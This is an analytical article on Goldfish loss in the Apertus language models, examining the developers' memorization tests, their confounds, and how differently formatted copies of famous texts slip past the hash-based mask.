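A second comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of goldfish loss. The Apertus team trained models on the same text that OLMo 2, another fully open model family, used in its first 20,000 training steps. Their models reached OLMo 2's loss with 46% fewer tokens at 1B parameters and 30% fewer at 7B, but the two recipes also differ in optimizer, activation function and normalization.

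It is just as hard to tell from Apertus's place in the rankings how much Goldfish loss lowered performance. The instruction-tuned 70B model scores 69.6% on MMLU, while the smaller OLMo 2 32B scores 77.9% and Llama 3.3 70B scores 87.5%. Those models also differ in training data and post-training, and a low learning rate is a more likely cause of the Apertus 70B model's lower score. Its developers suspected in 2025 that they had set the rate too low. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that when they continued the model's training a year later, doubling the rate gave better results in preliminary tests. To measure the effect of Goldfish loss at full scale, somebody would have to train a second 70B model without it.

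### Apertus 1.5 and Apertus Mini

The project released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July, according to Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model*. The developers continued pretraining the first Apertus models, with 4 trillion more tokens for the 8B model and 2 trillion for the 70B model, and added images and audio.

Xu and colleagues kept Goldfish loss in this continued pretraining and did not change its settings. The same tokens in a text stay masked only if the table of random numbers also stays the same. With a new table, the loss would include about 98% of the previously masked tokens the next time the text appeared.

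The team also extended the masks to image and audio tokens, which the model learned to predict only in the first stage. The released models cannot generate images or sound, so they could not output a memorized image. The masks can still limit what the parameters store, which matters if courts follow the Munich judges and treat memorization in the parameters as a copy.

The use of Goldfish loss is less clear in fine-tuning, the later phase that turns the model into an assistant. Xu and colleagues describe the data, learning rates and batch sizes of their supervised fine-tuning but don't mention Goldfish loss. Each model trained on more than 150 billion tokens in this phase, but less than 8% of the 8B model's tokens came from text-only examples. These examples came mostly from collections of questions and answers, with few long literary or journalistic texts to memorize. The evaluation chapter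 has no section on verbatim memorization, although the first Apertus report had one, so the effect of the additional training on recall is unknown.

The plan for deletion requests also changed. Swiss AI's model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, offers no output filter. It commits Swiss AI to removing the data from the training pipeline and releasing new weights at least twice a year. Version 1.5 started from the parameters of version 1.0, so removing a text from later training data would not by itself erase what the earlier model had memorized.

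According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the 16 compact Apertus Mini models were made differently, by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, and quantization, which stores parameters with fewer digits. They appear to belong to the Apertus-v1.1 family, with sizes from 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, which Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues present in *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026). That paper does not mention Goldfish loss or report any test of memorization.

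The small models' training objective may still preserve part of the protection. The developers ran the first Apertus 8B model over 1.7 trillion tokens of its own training text and recorded its predictions. They then trained the small models on a mixture of 90% those predictions and 10% the actual next token. Suppose the mask had excluded "bridge" from the large model's loss, so the large model gives "library" a probability of 40% and "bridge" only 20%. With the usual form of this objective, the small model's targets should be 36% for "library" and 28% for "bridge", so it would still tend to write "library". Standard loss would push "bridge" towards 100%. But where the large model has memorized a passage, the small model learns the memorized words from its predictions.

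## Does Apertus reproduce its training text?

In the developers' own tests, Apertus almost never reproduced long passages from books they had planted in its training data. The exceptions were famous works, such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, which exist online in many slightly different versions.

### The Gutenberg test

To measure how repetition affects memorization, researchers have to know how many times a model was trained on each text. Hernández-Cano and colleagues therefore planted probe sequences, texts that appear in the training data a set number of times. They took these texts from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright books. The texts are long and literary, like the novels a publisher might sue over, but the team could publish them for others to check.

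The first set of probes has 500 sequences for each number of repetitions, from 1 to 128, and the second has 167 new sequences for each. The team left another group of sequences out of the training data as a baseline. The first set appeared in the 70B model's first 9 trillion tokens of training, and the second in the next 3 trillion. The last 3 trillion tokens of pretraining contained no probes, so the model had time to forget the earlier ones.

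The team then prompted the models with up to 5,000 tokens from the start of each probe and scored the next 500. They tested the base models, before the fine-tuning that turns them into assistants. Testing base models makes sense for an open release, because a base model continues whatever text it receives, and anyone can fine-tune an assistant back towards that behaviour. But the test doesn't cover asking the assistant for a song by its title, the kind of simple request that produced the lyrics in the Munich case. The closest published figure comes from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that includes a copyright category, though the team reports only a combined score for all eight categories.

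The design, including the prompts from the start of each text, comes from the *Positional Fragility* experiment. Xu and colleagues found that recall in their standard-loss models dropped sharply when the prefix started 64 or 128 tokens into the training window, the text a model processes at once. A longer prefix made up for only part of the drop. Hiding the marker that opens each document made almost no difference, so the opening words themselves seem to trigger recall.

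### Scores near the baseline

Both Apertus models scored about 0.18 on Rouge-L at every repetition count and prefix length, about the same as for books that were not in their training data. The table compares Apertus 70B with the 8B standard-loss model from *Positional Fragility*, using prefixes of 500 tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, while nucleus sampling picks at random among the likely ones. The last two columns give the share of distinct tokens in Apertus's output; in the original books, this share is about 54%.

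| Repetitions | Standard-loss Llama 8B, greedy: Rouge-L | Apertus 70B, greedy: Rouge-L | Apertus 70B, nucleus: Rouge-L | Apertus 70B, greedy: distinct tokens | Apertus 70B, nucleus: distinct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.178 | 0.175 | 23% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.185 | 0.184 | 0.178 | 22% | 50% |
| 8 | 0.191 | 0.183 | 0.175 | 23% | 50% |
| 64 | 0.888 | 0.184 | 0.179 | 27% | 50% |
| 128 | 0.965 | 0.188 | 0.180 | 31% | 50% |

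Under greedy decoding, the score rises by 0.010 between 0 and 128 repetitions, which is five more matching tokens out of 500. The longest exact match grows from about 5 tokens to about 6.5.

These are averages, so a few copied passages would barely change them. In a group of 667 probes, one perfect copy raises the mean by 0.0012. Eight would produce the whole rise of 0.010, even if the other 659 scores did not change.

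The contrast with the Llama model also overstates what Goldfish loss achieved. Nobody has trained a version of Apertus with standard loss, and the two experiments differ in more than the loss. The Llama model's training data contained its 128 copies within 83 billion tokens, or one every 0.65 billion. Apertus 70B's contained one copy of a first-set probe about every 70 billion tokens. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens and found that models memorize the same planted text less well when the rest of the training data is larger. A standard-loss Apertus would therefore probably have scored well below 0.965, though nobody knows by how much.

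The placement of the probes may also have weakened recall. In one variant, Xu and colleagues put 4,000 tokens of changing text before each repeated passage. Even without Goldfish loss, their 8B model scored only 0.181 after 128 repetitions. Apertus's probes must be at least 5,500 tokens long to fit the longest prefix and its suffix, but its training window was 4,096 tokens for most of pretraining. The training program therefore had to split every probe, which could have weakened recall by itself, depending on where the pieces landed.

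Comparing two models that differ only in the loss would separate these effects, and the models could be smaller than 70B. The *Hubble* models come in pairs that differ only in whether the training data contains the planted texts. Researchers could train a similar pair, one with Goldfish loss and one without, at 8B parameters on 500 billion tokens, six times the training length of the existing Llama pairs.

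Rouge-L also misses text that a model has learned but cannot recite. In the variant where the preceding text changed, Rouge-L stayed at the baseline, but the 8B model's perplexity on the true continuation fell from 82 after one repetition to 3.6 after 128, so its parameters had clearly absorbed much of the text. The Apertus team's recall results cover only the text the models generated, not the probabilities they assigned to the original, so they don't measure how much the parameters store.

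### Could bad writing hide memorization?

A low Rouge-L score can also come from a model that has stopped writing sensible text. If the original passage describes a storm at sea and the model writes "the ship was lost" a hundred times, very few tokens will match, however much of the passage the model has memorized.

When Apertus continues unseen books under greedy decoding, it keeps returning to the same theme, so only 23% of the tokens in its continuations are distinct, less than half the share in the originals. Xu's thesis found that such loops can come from Goldfish loss, but also from training on a text too few times. In their report on Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues write that users of the first Apertus complained mostly about this kind of breakdown, especially in long conversations that switched between languages.

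To test whether loops in the output explained the low scores, Hernández-Cano and colleagues repeated the test with nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the smallest set of tokens that together have 90% of the probability. The output then had nearly as many distinct tokens as real books, but Rouge-L was still 0.175 for unseen probes and 0.180 for those repeated 128 times. Loops are therefore not the main reason for the low scores.

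Nucleus sampling is a weak way to attack a model, though. If the model has only partly memorized a passage, one unlucky draw can permanently divert the output from the original. An attacker could draw hundreds of continuations and keep the best, or use beam search. The team reports results only for greedy decoding and nucleus sampling. Beam search is the most obvious missing test, because it works better at low masking rates like that of Apertus.

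### Prompts from the middle of a text

The team also tested prompts that started up to 2,048 tokens into a probe, using only the highest-scoring 5% of probes. Recall rose and fell within a narrow range, without the sharp drop that Xu and colleagues found in standard-loss models. Which probes were recalled best changed with the starting point.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues suggest that the gaps keep the model from linking a long passage to its opening words, and that each starting point exposes a different stretch without gaps. That is plausible, but there are at least two other explanations. The training program may have split the probes at different points each time, which would have trained the model to continue from the middle. The highest-scoring probes also include famous works that appear widely on the web, where a quotation can start anywhere.

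Anyone testing Apertus can no longer assume that memorization is worst at the start of a text. The main results cover only prompts from the start, so they could miss passages that the model reproduces from later in the text.

### Does Apertus remember early text better?

Among the same top 5%, probes from the first set scored higher than probes from the second, in some cases by 0.1, or 50 tokens. Hernández-Cano and colleagues call this a potential primacy effect, meaning that the model retains text better when that text appears early in training. They warn that the second set may simply contain more difficult texts.

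Other research gives mixed evidence for a primacy effect. *Hubble* includes six 1B models trained on the planted texts in different phases of training, and Wei and colleagues found that models can forget text that stops appearing in their training data. They recommend placing sensitive material early, which would be bad advice if Apertus has a primacy effect. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that Pythia-1B, a small open model, does much of its memorizing early in training. That fits a primacy effect a little better, but it doesn't show that a model retains early text after training on trillions more tokens.

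The 70B model may simply have been trained on fewer copies of the second set than planned. The data mixture that contained this set held about 9.3 trillion tokens, and the model was trained on only about 3.4 trillion of them. If the training program drew on all sources in proportion to their size, the model received roughly a third of the planned copies, so 128 repetitions became about 46. The same calculation for the first set gives almost exactly the planned number.

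Chance could also matter, because 5% of a group of 167 is only eight probes. If the team chose the top 5% within each group, one extra Bible passage that the model reproduces perfectly would raise the average by about 0.1. The primacy effect is therefore a weak basis for deciding the order of training data.

### The texts that Apertus can recite

Of the 10,672 probes, 22 scored 0.7 or more, meaning at least 350 of the 500 tokens matched in the right order. All 22 came from canonical works, including Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible. The team's statement that neither model memorizes at any tested number of repetitions is therefore true only of the averages.

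These works appear in the probes and also many times in the ordinary web data. The web copies often have different line breaks, and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) sometimes splits a word differently because of a space before it. Either difference changes the hash.

Take the lines from Keats's *Endymion* that run "it will never / Pass into nothingness". Suppose the Gutenberg copy has a line break after "never" and a web page prints the words as prose. Use the toy hash from the previous section, again with M = 11, but let the window be four tokens long. Let the IDs be 2 for the line break, 9 for "never", 3 for "Pass", 5 for "into" and 7 for "nothingness":

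| Copy | Window | Product | Remainder | Number in the table | "nothingness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gutenberg | line break, Pass, into, nothingness | 210 | 1 | 0.013 | masked |
| Web page | never, Pass, into, nothingness | 945 | 10 | 0.460 | not masked |

The program masks "nothingness" in the Gutenberg copy because the number there is below 0.02, but the model trains on the word whenever it reads the web page.

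The Gutenberg probes have a line break about every 21.5 tokens, so almost every 50-token window contains at least two, and a copy with different line breaks gets an unrelated mask nearly everywhere. In a 500-token passage, two unrelated masks have an 82% chance of sharing no masked token. With three versions, there is a 99.6% chance that no token is masked in all of them. When that happens, the model can train on every token in at least one version, and it can learn the whole passage if each version appears often enough in the training data.

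The 22 failures are harmless in themselves because the Bible and *Hamlet* are in the public domain. But the hash works the same way on copyrighted text. The copyrighted texts most at risk are probably those that many sites copy in different layouts, such as song lyrics, news agency stories, well-known poems and the most quoted pages of bestsellers.

We don't know how many copies of a text must be in the training data before Apertus can reproduce it, because the team did not publish counts for the works it reproduced. Very few copyrighted texts are as common online as the Bible, so this problem probably doesn't affect most novels. Since the training data is public, researchers could count the copies of some popular copyrighted texts and prompt Apertus with those texts, which would be more informative than another test on obscure Gutenberg books.

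Normalizing the text before hashing, as the original Goldfish paper recommends, would solve part of the problem. A hash that ignored line breaks and spaces would have treated both copies of *Endymion* alike, but it would not help with editions that differ in spelling or punctuation.

Apertus 1.5 shows the same weakness in short texts on a small scale. Its developers found that one collection of image captions still contained fragments of the instructions used to generate them, and that the pretrained model occasionally reproduced those instructions. The fragments appear next to different images or captions, so the mask presumably falls on different tokens each time.

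### Tables and lists

Some high scores come from text that a model could continue without having memorized it. For example, a model can predict "Chapter III" from "Chapter I" and "Chapter II", and recipe lists and tables follow similar patterns. Suffixes with fewer distinct tokens tended to have higher Rouge-L scores, with correlations of −0.54 in the first set of probes and −0.45 in the second.

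Hernández-Cano and colleagues treat suffixes in which at most 40% of the tokens are distinct as mostly templates, and filter them out when they look for memorized literature. This is reasonable for a table of contents but riskier for songs and poems with a refrain, which also repeat many of their words. Applying the same cutoff to lyrics could exclude the texts that a collecting society would complain about.

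### Tests without published results

The team planted other material that would answer some of the open questions, and its 2025 report describes this material without giving any results:

| Planted material | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Random strings of tokens or characters | Pure memorization, since nobody can guess a random token from its context |
| Invented personal data | Whether short private details leak |
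| Random strings after different openings, designed to get around the hash | How badly near-duplicates weaken the mask |
| 100 fictional events, with 15 documents about each | Whether the model learns the content of a text without its wording |

The team kept a quarter of the documents about the fictional events out of training and repeated the others 10, 100 or 1,000 times. Comparing the groups would show how much the model learned about an event beyond the sentences in its training data.

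No results for any of this seem to have appeared since. Hernández-Cano and colleagues repeat the claim about verbatim recall in the ACL version, but they base it on the Gutenberg probes, which are long. For short personal data, the only evidence is still what can be calculated from masking 2% of tokens, along with experiments on other models.

There also seems to be no independent test of verbatim recall in Apertus. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) examines both Apertus models at many points in pretraining, but it tests when they follow memorized patterns instead of the examples in a prompt, not whether they recite training passages. Before the release of Apertus 1.5, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 organizations checked whether the new models were ready for deployment, for example whether they still worked in compressed form.
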